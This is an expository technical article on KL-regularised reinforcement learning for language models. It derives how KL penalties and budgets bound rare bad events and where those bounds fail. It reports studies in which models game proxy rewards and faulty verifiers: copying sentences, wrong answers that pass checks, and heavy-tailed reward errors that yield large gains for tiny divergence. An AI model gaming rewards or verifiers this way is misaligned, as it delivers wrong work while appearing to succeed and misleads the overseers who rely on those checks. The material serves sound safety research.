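# How KL-regularised agents fail, and the formal arguments that show it

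## What a KL-regularised agent is

A KL-regularised agent seeks high reward, subject to a penalty or limit on how far its behaviour departs from a more familiar pattern. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a numerical score, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. "KL" stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure from information theory of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Designers add the penalty or limit mainly because they do not fully trust the reward. The best-known use of KL regularisation is in fine-tuning language models, which write text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time.

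For example, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make GPT-2, an early language model, write more cheerfully (*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, 2019). They gave it a passage from a book and had it write the next 24 tokens. Human labellers saw four continuations at a time and picked the most positive and happy one. The team used about 5,000 of these choices to train a reward model, a separate network that scores texts to predict which one labellers would pick. They then used reinforcement learning to train GPT-2 to write continuations with high scores.

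A policy assigns a probability to each action in each situation. In this example the situation is the passage, the action is the continuation y, and the policy π is the language model, which writes y with probability π(y). (The formulas below leave the passage out.) The reward r(y) is the reward model's score. It is a proxy reward, an imperfect stand-in for the true utility, which is what the designers want and which the agent never observes. The two can differ widely. When Ziegler and colleagues applied the same method to summarising news articles, the tuned model copied whole sentences from the article 98% of the time, and labellers still preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 84% of cases, perhaps because copying is quick to check. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy reward as the sum of true utility and an error term, which lets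 them study what happens when the error is occasionally enormous.

The reference policy, π₀, is the policy from which the designers measure the agent's departures. Other papers call it the base, prior or default policy. For Ziegler and colleagues, it was the language model before reinforcement learning. The trusted policy is the one that people can rely on to avoid the bad outcomes in question, and it usually belongs to human demonstrators. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) requires only that the demonstrators would not do the particular thing that worries the designers. Nobody can look up the probability that a careful human would write a given sentence, so in practice the reference policy is a model that has learned to predict what people write, rather than the trusted policy itself.

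### Measuring the departure

The KL divergence of π from π₀ is

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π₀(y) ), summed over every possible y.

The KL divergence of π from π₀ is the logarithm of how many times more likely π makes an action than π₀ does, averaged over the actions π takes. Natural logarithms give the answer in nats and base-2 logarithms give it in bits; one bit is about 0.693 nats. The divergence is zero when the policies agree and positive otherwise. Cohen and colleagues interpret it in terms of an observer who watches the actions and tries to work out which policy is producing them. If it is π, the KL divergence is the amount of evidence for π that the observer can expect to collect.

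Suppose the reference policy π₀ chooses action A nine times in ten and action B one time in ten, while the new policy π chooses each half the time. Then KL(π‖π₀) = 0.5·ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5·ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511 nats, or about 0.74 bits. Swapping the two policies gives 0.368 nats, so the measure is not symmetrical. The order matters for safety because KL(π‖π₀) is infinite if π ever chooses an action that π₀ never chooses, even once in a billion times, since the ratio in the formula then has a zero denominator. The penalty can be small, however, when π drops an action that π₀ sometimes chooses. If π never chose B in this example, KL(π‖π₀) would be ln(1/0.9), or 0.105 nats.

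If π₀ makes an action very unlikely but still possible, the penalty for making it likely grows in proportion to the logarithm of its rarity. Raising the probability of B from 0.1 to 0.5 adds a penalty of 0.51 nats, as above, while raising it by the same 0.4 from one in a million adds 4.85 nats. A measure that only subtracted probabilities would treat the two changes as equal. This direction of the divergence penalises the second far more, which is why Cohen and colleagues call it "safety-conscious". A standard language model gives every token some probability, however small, so its penalties are nearly always graded in this way rather than infinite.

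### Penalty and budget

Designers can impose the constraint as a KL penalty. The agent then maximises

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β·KL(π‖π₀),

where E denotes the average over what π does and β is a positive number that sets the price of departure in units of reward per nat. Or they can set a KL budget, in which case the agent maximises E[r(y)] alone, subject to KL(π‖π₀) staying below a fixed limit. The difference shows when the reward is very large. Under a penalty, a high enough reward justifies any finite departure; a budget holds whatever the reward.

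In practice, the penalty is computed on sampled text rather than by summing over all possible texts. Ziegler and colleagues sampled a continuation, took its score from the reward model and subtracted β·log(π(y)/π₀(y)), which averages to β times the KL divergence. They found that training runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different distances from π₀, which made the runs hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore let β vary, raising it slightly when the divergence was above a target and lowering it when below. The targets were 10 nats for cheerful continuations and 6 for descriptive ones. Such a target works like a KL budget, except that it also pushes the agent to use the whole budget.

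### The best policy under a penalty

The penalised objective has an exact solution. Write Z for the sum of π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β) over all y, and define

π*(y) = π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β·log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β·log Z. Put the right-hand side in place of r(y) in the objective. The terms in π₀ cancel, and what remains is

J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*).

Only the last term depends on π. It is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the one best policy. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) contains a proof of this kind for any β. The result is usually written π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β), leaving out the constant Z, which only makes the probabilities add up to one. This policy multiplies each text's probability under the reference policy by a factor that grows exponentially with the text's reward.

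In the two-action case, suppose A earns a reward of 0, B earns a reward of 1, and π₀ chooses B 10% of the time. The best policy then depends on β as follows.

| β | Probability of B under π* | KL(π*‖π₀), in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.109 | 0.0005 |
| 1 | 0.232 | 0.073 |
| 0.5 | 0.451 | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 0.9996 | 2.30 |

With a high β, the agent barely changes from its starting policy, and lowering β lets it move further away to get more reward. A budget can produce the same policy as a penalty. For example, a designer who set a budget of 0.41 nats would get the policy in the third row of the table.

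Only the ratio r/β enters the formula, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, and β can't be interpreted without knowing the scale of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues fixed that scale by giving the reward model a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on texts from the reference policy. They set β to 0.1 for news summaries. At the exact optimum, a summary that scores one standard deviation above another has its odds relative to the other multiplied by e¹⁰, about 22,000. For summaries of Reddit posts they used 0.03, and the same advantage multiplies the odds by roughly 300 trillion, so the optimum can be very far from π₀ even when the penalty looks substantial.

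Training may not reach that optimum. In a smaller experiment, Ziegler and colleagues replaced the labellers with an automatic sentiment classifier and estimated the reward of π* by reweighting many continuations sampled from the reference policy. After two million training continuations, their model's reward was still well below that estimate, though longer training closed most of the gap.

### From single choices to whole trajectories

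An agent that acts many times in a row accumulates divergence as it goes. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The logarithm of a ratio of products is a sum of logarithms, so averaging over what π does yields the chain rule:

KL(whole trajectory) = E[ Σ KL( π(·|h) ‖ π₀(·|h) ) ], summed over steps, where h is the history up to that step.

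The KL divergence between two policies over whole trajectories is the expected sum of their divergences at each step. This holds even when the environment is random, because the probabilities of its random events are the same under both policies and cancel. *Information Asymmetry in KL-Regularized RL* (Galashov, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2019) uses this step-by-step form for the objective of agents in general, with a discount on later steps.

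The average is taken over the histories that π produces, so it depends on how the reference policy π₀ would act in situations the agent has steered into, including ones π₀ would rarely reach. The agent need not spread its departures from π₀ evenly. Ten nats over a 24-token continuation is about 0.42 nats per token, but the agent could follow π₀ for most of the text and concentrate nearly all of the divergence in two or three tokens. The period that a limit covers also matters. A limit of ten nats per reply allows 10,000 nats over a thousand replies, whereas Cohen and colleagues study a limit on the agent's entire lifetime, treated as one long episode.

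### Why designers use it, and where it came from

A reward model learns from a limited set of texts but has to score whatever the agent produces. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, say the penalty serves partly to keep the policy from producing outputs too different from those the reward model saw in training. They had reason to want this, since labellers in their tests liked the summaries better after light optimisation and worse after heavy optimisation. Without any penalty, the agent can produce nonsense. One continuation that Ziegler and colleagues print from such a run includes the words "flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

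The KL penalty would also be useful with a perfect reward. An agent that only maximises reward gains no reward from variety, so its best policy is to produce the single highest-scoring text every time, and the penalty works against this collapse. For the cheerful continuations, the labellers judged style, and Ziegler and colleagues relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. The penalty also steadies training. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of reinforcement learning from human feedback, discusses it as a remedy for the inaccurate updates that errors in the reward model cause.

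Training runs often include a second KL term, separate from this penalty. The OpenAI experiments used proximal policy optimisation, which, as *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) points out, has an implicit KL penalty of its own. That penalty measures the distance from a recent version of the policy, so it controls how fast the policy changes but doesn't limit how far it can eventually move from π₀ over many small steps.

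KL regularisation is older than its use in language models. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, took it from KL control, a branch of control theory that they trace to papers by Todorov, Kappen, Rawlik and others from 2007 to 2012. They trained a network to predict the next note in melodies, froze a copy as the reference policy, and rewarded a second network for obeying rules of music theory and staying close to the copy. They kept it close because the reward was imperfect, as no set of rules fully captures what makes a tune pleasant. Ziegler and colleagues replaced the rules with a reward model trained on human choices, and Stiennon and colleagues scaled the method up for summaries.

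The recipe became widely known through OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The developers trained a language model on answers written by people, trained a reward model on people's rankings of answers, and then ran reinforcement learning with a penalty at each token for departing from the model from the first stage. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* later set the penalty to zero for most of its reinforcement-learning experiments.

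*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the closed-form optimum as the result of Bayesian inference, which reweights a prior distribution by how well each possibility fits the evidence. In π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β), the reference policy serves as the prior and the exponential of the reward as the evidence. If r(y) is the log probability that a text is inoffensive, and β is 1, then π* is exactly the reference policy conditioned on writing something inoffensive. A large β gives a modest update, while a small β amounts to treating the evidence as close to certain, as *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) also points out. Korbak and colleagues value this view because it separates choosing a target distribution from approximating it. Better training brings the agent closer to the target but does not fix a bad target.

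That target can be flawed because of the reward, the reference policy or the measure of distance. Any error in the reward is exponentiated. Ziegler and colleagues ran training overnight with a bug that reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, so training favoured the lowest-rated text that was still natural language. Labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the model soon wrote nothing else, whatever the prompt. If the reference policy gives some probability to something the trusted policy would never do, the agent can amplify that probability while incurring only a finite KL penalty. The measure of distance depends only on probabilities, so an action that is not unusual under π₀ incurs little penalty, even if its consequences would be grave.

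## What a KL limit guarantees when the reference policy is trusted

Suppose the reference policy π₀ is exactly the trusted policy and almost never causes a particular disaster. A KL limit then guarantees a bound on the probability that the agent causes that disaster. Cohen and colleagues describe the guarantee as meaning that very bad outcomes that are unlikely under the reference policy remain very unlikely. The guarantee is strong for small KL budgets but weak for budgets of the size that Ziegler and colleagues used.

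### A bound on any bad event

Let E be a bad event, meaning any set of trajectories that the designers want to avoid, such as all those in which the agent deletes a customer's files. Let p be the probability of E under π₀ and q its probability under the new policy π. Now sort all trajectories into two bins, those in E and those outside it. Sorting discards information, so it can't make the two policies easier to tell apart, and the KL divergence between the full policies is at least the divergence between the two-bin versions:

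KL(π‖π₀) ≥ q·ln(q/p) + (1−q)·ln((1−q)/(1−p)).

Splitting the logarithms turns the right-hand side into q·ln(1/p) + (1−q)·ln(1/(1−p)) − H(q), where H(q) = −q·ln q − (1−q)·ln(1−q) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q. The middle term is never negative, and H(q) is never more than ln 2. If the KL budget is b nats, it follows that b ≥ q·ln(1/p) − ln 2, or

q ≤ (b + ln 2) / ln(1/p).

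For a one-in-a-million event under the trusted policy, ln(1/p) is 13.8. The table compares this simple bound with the exact maximum, found by setting the two-outcome divergence equal to b and solving for q.

| KL budget, in nats | Exact maximum of q | Simple bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 5.7% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 12.3% |
| 5 | 41.1% | 41.2% |
| 10 | 76.3% | 77.4% |
| 13.8 | 100% | no limit |

An agent can reach this maximum exactly by multiplying the probability of every trajectory in E by q/p and that of every other trajectory by (1−q)/(1−p). The agent then acts, with probability q, as the trusted policy does on the rare occasions when E happens, and otherwise as the trusted policy does the rest of the time. A KL limit of 0.1 nats allows a 1.2% chance of disaster, which is 12,000 times the original risk.

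*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) applies the same two-outcome formula to a desirable event, a language model's answer passing an automatic check. The formula gives the minimum KL divergence needed to raise the pass rate from the reference policy's rate, p, to any chosen level. Passing every time requires −ln p. The derivation doesn't depend on whether the event is good or bad, so a KL limit that blocks a rare disaster also blocks an equally rare success.

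The bound covers every event at once, so designers do not have to list the disasters they fear. It covers consequences in the world as well as the agent's own outputs, since the environment's randomness adds nothing to the divergence. If the trusted policy would never cause E, so that p is zero, then an agent with any finite budget will never cause E either.

The guarantee is weak because it depends on the logarithm of the event's probability under the trusted policy, so making the event far rarer under that policy lowers the limit much less than proportionally. If the probability is one in a trillion, a million times lower than before, a budget of 10 nats lets the agent raise it to 38.6%, about half the earlier figure. To hold an event to 1% under the same budget, the designers would need a trusted policy that causes it with a probability of about 10⁻⁴³⁷. Shrinking the budget works far better.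 For the one-in-a-million event, a budget of 0.08 nats is enough to keep the agent's probability of causing it below 1%.

Ziegler and colleagues set a KL target of 10 nats, which is enough for a policy to always produce an event that has at least a 1 in 22,000 chance under the reference policy. This can do little harm in a 24-token story continuation, but the same target would be a poor safeguard for an agent with access to someone's bank account.

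### Only the total counts

The b in the bound is the divergence over the whole trajectory, however it is distributed across tokens. Suppose an agent writes a 2,000-token reply and copies π₀ exactly except at one token, where it always picks an option to which π₀ gives a probability of one in a million. The divergence is 13.8 nats over the whole reply, or 0.007 nats per token. That one token could confirm a bank transfer, so a low average doesn't show that the reply is safe.

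Widespread changes add much more to the KL divergence. A mild change of style that adds 0.1 nats at every token adds up to 200 nats over the same reply. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) relies on this arithmetic. It concerns models that learn by agreeing with the majority of their own sampled answers, and could therefore cheat by abandoning reasoning and always giving the same answer. One of its lemmas states that if such a collapse changes a fixed fraction of the tokens by some minimum amount, its KL divergence grows at least in proportion to the length of the reasoning. An agent that needs only one decisive departure doesn't meet this condition, and its KL divergence doesn't grow with length. A limit on the total can therefore rule out a harmless change of style while allowing a brief, harmful act.

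Designers could instead limit the divergence at each step. With a cap of 0.01 nats per step, the agent can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million action to at most 0.16% at any step, which is an improvement if the agent has only one chance to do harm. But if it has the same chance at each of 2,000 steps, the probability that it takes the action at least once can reach about 96%, compared with 0.2% for the trusted policy. The per-step caps add up to 20 nats over those steps, and the bound for total divergence applies to that sum.

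The same accumulation happens across conversations. A budget of 0.1 nats per reply allows the one-in-a-million event in about 12 of every thousand replies. A lifetime budget prevents this accumulation, but the agent can save that budget for later, which is central to the universal-prior theorem.

Moving the reference policy has a similar effect. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) periodically replaces the reference model for an image generator with a recent copy of the generator being trained, because a fixed reference increasingly holds back learning. Each replacement restarts the KL limit from a less trustworthy reference. With a limit of only 0.1 nats per stage, an agent that uses all of it to make one event more likely can raise that event's probability from one in a million to 1.2%, then to 8.7%, then to about 24%.

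### Faults the trusted policy already has

Human demonstrators who would never empty a stranger's bank account may still flatter, guess or cut corners. The KL limit gives little protection against faults they commit regularly, because making a 2% habit universal takes only 3.9 nats of divergence from the reference policy, compared with 13.8 nats to make a one-in-a-million event certain.

Whether the agent will amplify such a fault depends on the reward. Write the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, π*(y) = π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/Z, for two answers, y₁ and y₂, and divide. The constant Z cancels, which leaves

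π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = [π₀(y₁)/π₀(y₂)]·exp((r₁−r₂)/β).

Under the odds rule, training to the optimum multiplies the reference policy's odds between two answers by exp(Δr/β), where Δr is the difference between their rewards. Other answers don't affect these odds.

Suppose the proxy reward mistakenly scores the worse of two answers 0.5 higher than the better one, and β is 0.1. Optimisation then multiplies the odds of the worse answer by e⁵, or about 148. If the trusted policy gave the better answer 99% of the time, the optimised agent gives the worse one 60% of the time. The optimised agent's KL divergence from the trusted policy is about 2.1 nats.

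He et al. use the odds rule to diagnose reward hacking in image generators. When they rewarded a model for rendering legible text, it produced the text on noisy images with blurry backgrounds. They argue that the exponential does harm only where the proxy reward ranks a worse image above a better one, so penalising every image also slows harmless learning. In a small simulation, a large β kept the agent from improving its reward, while a small β led it to produce only a few kinds of output. They therefore penalise only images whose proxy score is suspiciously high compared with the scores of two other reward models. Penalising around 10% of images was enough to prevent hacking in their experiments. This method depends on the other two models not sharing the proxy's mistake.

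The odds rule also gives a guarantee for KL penalties, which can be stronger than the guarantee for a KL budget. Suppose every reward lies between 0 and R. Then the optimal policy multiplies the odds of E by at most exp(R/β), because no trajectory in E gains more than that factor relative to any trajectory outside it. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, an event with a one-in-a-million chance under the reference policy can reach a probability of at most 2.2%, whatever mistakes the reward contains. A hard budget of 10 nats would let the same event reach 76%.

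However, halving β to 0.05 raises the ceiling from 2.2% to 99.8%. If the reward has no upper limit, there is no such ceiling, so unbounded reward errors need separate treatment.

### Pass/fail rewards and the hacked share

Many developers now train language models on mathematics and programming using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which replaces the learned reward model with an automatic checker, or verifier. The verifier compares an answer with a known solution, or runs a program against tests, and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Verifiers make mistakes, since a program can pass the available tests and still be wrong. Here, a hacked answer is an incorrect answer that the verifier accepts.

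At the KL-regularised optimum, the hacked share of accepted answers is the same as in the reference policy. Every accepted answer has a reward of 1, so the optimum multiplies the probability of each by the same factor, exp(1/β)/Z. The share is the total probability of hacked answers divided by the total probability of accepted ones, so this factor cancels for every value of β.

Suppose the reference policy's answers to a problem are correct 10% of the time, hacked 2% of the time and rejected 88% of the time. Hacked answers then make up 2/12, or 16.7%, of the accepted answers.

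| β | Correct | Hacked | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 10% | 2% | 88% |
| 1 | 22.5% | 4.5% | 73.0% |
| 0.2 | 79.4% | 15.9% | 4.7% |
| Limit as β approaches 0 | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0% |

Dymetman proves that as β shrinks, the optimum approaches the reference policy conditioned on acceptance, which is what one would get by sampling from the reference and discarding whatever the verifier rejects. Among all policies that always pass, this one is closest to the reference in KL divergence. In the example it is 2.1 nats away, so even a fairly tight KL limit would allow it. Dymetman also notes that one can infer little about the result from β alone. Reaching a 90% pass rate takes a β of 0.23 when the reference passes 10% of the time, and 0.45 when it passes half the time.

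How bad this is depends on what a hacked answer does. If it is merely useless, like a rejected one, the agent in the table has improved from 10% to 83% correct, and further optimisation never makes it worse. If hacked answers do damage that rejected answers do not, the agent now does more than eight times as much of that damage, even though its verifier score is perfect.

The proof applies to each problem separately, so the hacked share of accepted answers can still change across a set of problems. For example, a reference might be correct 90% of the time and never hack on an easy problem, but be correct 1% of the time and hack 1% of the time on a hard one. Across both problems, about 1% of its accepted answers are hacked. As β approaches zero, the agent's pass rate approaches 100% on both problems, and the overall hacked share approaches 25%. Half of the accepted answers on the hard problem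 are hacked throughout, but the verifier initially accepts very few answers to that problem.

### When training departs from the optimum

Real training changes one set of network parameters in small steps, often with little or no KL penalty, and may not reach the optimum. Two papers from 2026 examine what happens to hacked answers during training.

In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) used a setting small enough to calculate every probability exactly. A transformer with about 100,000 parameters solved 64 single-digit multiplication problems, giving each answer as a two-digit number. The verifier accepted the right answer to each problem and one designated wrong answer. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer, from one to all 64, while keeping the total number of verifier errors constant. Before reinforcement learning, the model was correct 44% of the time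 and its average hacked share was 12.8%.

Their explanation is that the model uses the same parameters for every problem, so when the verifier rewards a wrong number on one problem, the update tends to make that number more likely on the others too. When the verifier rejects the number, the update makes it less likely on every problem. Updates from the other 63 problems therefore counteract a wrong answer that the verifier accepts on only one, but no updates counteract a wrong answer that it accepts on all of them.

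The results mostly followed this pattern. The average hacked share fell to 2.5% when each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, and ended at 16.0% when all problems shared one. The second figure is uncertain, because the ten runs ranged from 2% to 56% and their median was below the starting value. With a learning rate three times as high, the hacked share rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the network, the result no longer depended on whether problems shared a wrong answer, which is good evidence for their explanation.

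In the case where training had nearly eliminated the hacks, adding a KL penalty with a β of 0.3 brought the hacked share back to its starting value and reduced accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. As the cancellation proof predicts, the penalty preserved the reference policy's mixture of right and wrong accepted answers, which was worse than the mixture that training would otherwise have reached. The same pull towards the reference would help where training amplifies hacks.

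Li and colleagues compared two repairs to the verifier that removed equally many errors. One targeted the wrong answer shared by all problems, and the other targeted the scattered wrong answers. Fixing the shared error left the model 8 percentage points more accurate than fixing the scattered ones at the standard learning rate, and 38 points more accurate at the higher one. They suggest that differences in how widely errors are shared may explain why some studies find that models merely inherit hacks while others find that training amplifies them, but they haven't tested this on large language models. They also planted the wrong answers in their experiment, and a tiny network doing multiplication may not generalise the way a large one does.

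Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, ask when the hacked share grows in general. Their analysis assumes a fixed verifier that never rejects a correct answer, training in infinitely small and noiseless steps, and no KL penalty. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the directions of parameter change that most quickly raise the log probability of correct, hacked and rejected answers respectively, and let h be the current hacked share. They prove that the hacked share grows exactly when

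(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + h·‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0.

The term with h is never negative. It appears because hacked answers contribute to the reward signal in proportion to how common they already are, so hacking can reinforce itself. The other term can be positive or negative. It is negative, and slows hacking, when changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour correct answers over hacked ones.

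Moya and colleagues tested the prediction on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model. The task was to replace digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint in which only those two digits were right. They first trained the model on a mixture of 30% correct, 30% hacked and 40% rejected answers, then ran 20 rounds of reinforcement learning. By the end, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. If the model had started with that mixture on every prompt and reached the KL-regularised optimum for a small β, about half its answers would have been correct. Ordinary training can therefore end far from the closed-form solution, at least on a task built to make hacking easy.

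Moya and colleagues also prove that nobody can reliably fix this from the verifier's output alone. The verifier could accept the same answers in two possible worlds, with the correct answers in one being the hacked answers in the other. Training would produce identical records in both, so any adjustment based on those records that suppresses hacks in one world would suppress correct answers in the other. They extend the argument to regularisation. This is a worst-case result over every possible assignment of right and wrong. A designer with good reason to trust the reference policy has information beyond the verifier's output, and can rule out worlds in which most of that policy's accepted answers are wrong. But the KL penalty uses that information only to preserve the reference policy's proportions among accepted answers.

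The proposed remedy is to audit some accepted answers for correctness and lower the probability of the hacks the audits find, without slowing the rise in acceptance. Accuracy on the digit task reached 97.2% with every accepted answer audited and 95.2% with a quarter audited, although the supporting theorem assumes that the audits cover every hack the policy produces.

### Loss of diversity

Reinforcement learning tends to make language models' outputs less varied, and the odds rule helps explain why. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that the objective itself often causes mode collapse, the narrowing onto a few kinds of output, so even perfect optimisation with unlimited data would leave little variety.

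Small differences in reward are one cause. Suppose the reference policy finds two answers equally likely and one scores 0.1 higher. With β at 0.001, a value that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, the optimum makes the higher-scoring answer e¹⁰⁰ (roughly 10⁴³) times more likely. A reward model can't measure quality precisely enough to justify such a strong preference.

When two answers have equal rewards, the optimal policy keeps the reference policy's odds between them. If the reference writes one correct proof 15 times as often as another, so does the optimal policy, whatever the value of β. When rewards and reference probabilities both differ, β determines which answer is more likely. In one simulation, the common answer had a reward of 0.75 and a log probability of −4.05 under the reference, while the rare answer had a reward of 1 and a log probability of −5.95. The more likely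 answer should therefore change at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13, and it did change between 0.15 and 0.10.

GX-Chen and colleagues count an optimum as diverse, rather than collapsed, only if it gives every high-reward answer a high probability. By that standard, a policy that keeps the reference's proportions among correct answers can fail. Dymetman regards the same policy as ideal because it stays as close to the reference as it can while giving only correct answers. The abstract of the ICLR version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, has the more careful wording that common settings "tend to specify" concentrated targets.

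*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) appears to contradict this claim. It argues that KL regularisation prevents mode collapse because the optimum gives every action some probability as long as the reference does. The mathematics is correct, but a probability of 10⁻⁴³ satisfies it, and no user would ever see an answer that unlikely. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximising average reward and describes the KL penalty as merely a counterweight. This fits the odds rule, because raising β always moves the optimum back towards the reference. The penalty therefore does not cause the narrowing, but it is often too weak to stop it.

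Some developers reverse the direction of the divergence and penalise KL(π₀‖π), known as the forward KL, in the hope of covering more of the reference's range. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that a large enough ratio of reward gap to β still produces almost total concentration on the best-scoring strategy. If two strategies start out equally likely, the higher-scoring one reaches 99% probability when the reward gap is about 50 times β, compared with 4.6 times β under the usual penalty.

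Some of the collapse in practice comes from limits on what the policy can represent and from how it is trained. Dymetman constructed a case with 27 possible three-token sequences, where the verifier accepts a sequence if its last token matches its first. The policy could look back only one token, so it could not represent the ideal distribution, which spreads probability over all nine valid sequences in the reference's proportions. With β at 0.2 it put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token, and with β at 0.1 it put 97% on just one. All valid sequences earned the same reward, so the optimum over all policies would have kept the variety. A policy that could represent the ideal also collapsed when training began directly with a small β. Starting from the solution for a moderate β largely avoided this.

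GX-Chen and colleagues propose fixing the objective by changing the rewards. They set a threshold for what counts as a good answer and take z, the good answer with the highest probability under the reference policy π₀. They then give every good answer y the reward r(z) + β·(log π₀(z) − log π₀(y)). The second term is larger for rarer answers and exactly cancels the differences in their probability under π₀, so all good answers are equally likely at the optimum. They report gains in quality and diversity for language models and models that design molecules.

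This repair removes a protection when the agent's reward is unreliable. In the earlier problem, the reference policy is correct 10% of the time and hacks 2% of the time, and ordinary KL regularisation keeps the hacked share at 16.7%. If the 10% is one standard answer and the 2% is made up of a hundred different hacks, the modified rewards make each hack as likely as the correct answer, and the hacked share rises to 99%.

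## Reward errors with heavy tails

Many reward models produce unbounded rewards, so the exp(R/β) guarantee for KL penalties does not cover them. Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL constraint can then fail completely, even when the reference policy is trustworthy and the agent's KL divergence from it is tiny. Whether it fails depends mainly on how often the reward contains very large errors.

The proxy reward is the true utility, V, plus an error, X. Each text has a value of V and of X, so sampling texts from the reference policy π₀ gives each quantity a probability distribution. The error is heavy-tailed if, for every positive s, exp(sx)·P(X > x) grows without limit as x increases, which means that the probability of an error larger than x falls more slowly than any decaying exponential. Lognormal distributions and power laws are heavy-tailed. In a light-tailed distribution, this probability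 falls at least as fast as some decaying exponential, as it does in normal distributions and all bounded ones.

### A large reward for a tiny divergence

Kwa and colleagues' first theorem states that, for any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, there is another distribution with an arbitrarily large mean and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original.

The construction uses a threshold t and a constant c. It raises the total probability of values above t to c/t, keeping their relative proportions, and scales down the other probabilities to compensate. The values above t then contribute at least (c/t)·t = c to the mean, and the KL divergence is at most about (c/t)·ln(1/P(X > t)). With a heavy tail, ln(1/P(X > t)) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as t increases, while the contribution to the mean stays at c or more. Since c can be any number,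 the mean can be arbitrarily large.

Suppose the true utility is constant and the error has P(X > x) = x⁻³ for x ≥ 1, so its mean is 1.5. The table shows the construction with c = 10.

| Threshold t | P(X > t) under π₀ | Raised to | KL, in nats | Rise in mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 10% | 1.06 | 14.9 |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1% | 0.15 | 15.0 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻¹² | 0.1% | 0.02 | 15.0 |
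| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 15.0 |

In the third row, the agent behaves like the reference policy 999 times in a thousand, yet its average reward rises from 1.5 to 16.5. A stricter KL limit only pushes it towards rarer and larger errors. The mean can also grow while the divergence shrinks. When t is ten billion, raising the probability that X > t to t^(−0.8) adds 150 to the mean, with a KL divergence of about half a millionth of a nat.

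A KL penalty works no better than a fixed limit on KL divergence. Even with β = 1,000, the policy in the last row gains 15 in reward and loses only about 0.3 to the penalty. The penalised objective has no maximum for any value of β, and the usual formula for the best policy can't be used because its normalising constant Z is infinite.

If X instead has an exponential tail, with P(X > x) = exp(−x), then ln(1/P(X > t)) = t, and the same construction has a KL divergence of about c nats however high the threshold is. The agent needs roughly one nat for each unit of reward, and choosing rarer errors doesn't reduce this.

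### The exponential-moment inequality

By the identity J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*) from the first section, J(π) is at most β·log Z, which limits what a given divergence can buy. Replacing the reward by any quantity f and writing λ for 1/β gives

E_π[f] ≤ ( KL(π‖π₀) + ln E_ref[exp(λf)] ) / λ, for every λ > 0,

where E_ref is the average under the reference policy. The quantity E_ref[exp(λf)] is an exponential moment of f. If it is finite for some λ, a limit on the KL divergence limits the average of f. For a heavy-tailed f it is infinite for every λ, so the inequality gives no limit, and the construction above shows that there is none to find.

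For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the inequality implies that a policy with a KL divergence of b nats can raise the average by at most b/λ + λσ²/2. Choosing λ to minimise this bound gives σ√(2b). *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same bound for every sub-Gaussian reward, meaning one whose exponential moments are no larger than those of a normal distribution.

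At a divergence of 0.02 nats, the mean of a normally distributed reward can rise by at most 0.2σ. The x⁻³ distribution has a standard deviation of 0.87, so a normal reward with the same standard deviation would rise by at most about 0.17, whereas the heavy-tailed reward rose by 15. To raise the normal reward by 15, the agent would need a divergence of 150 nats.

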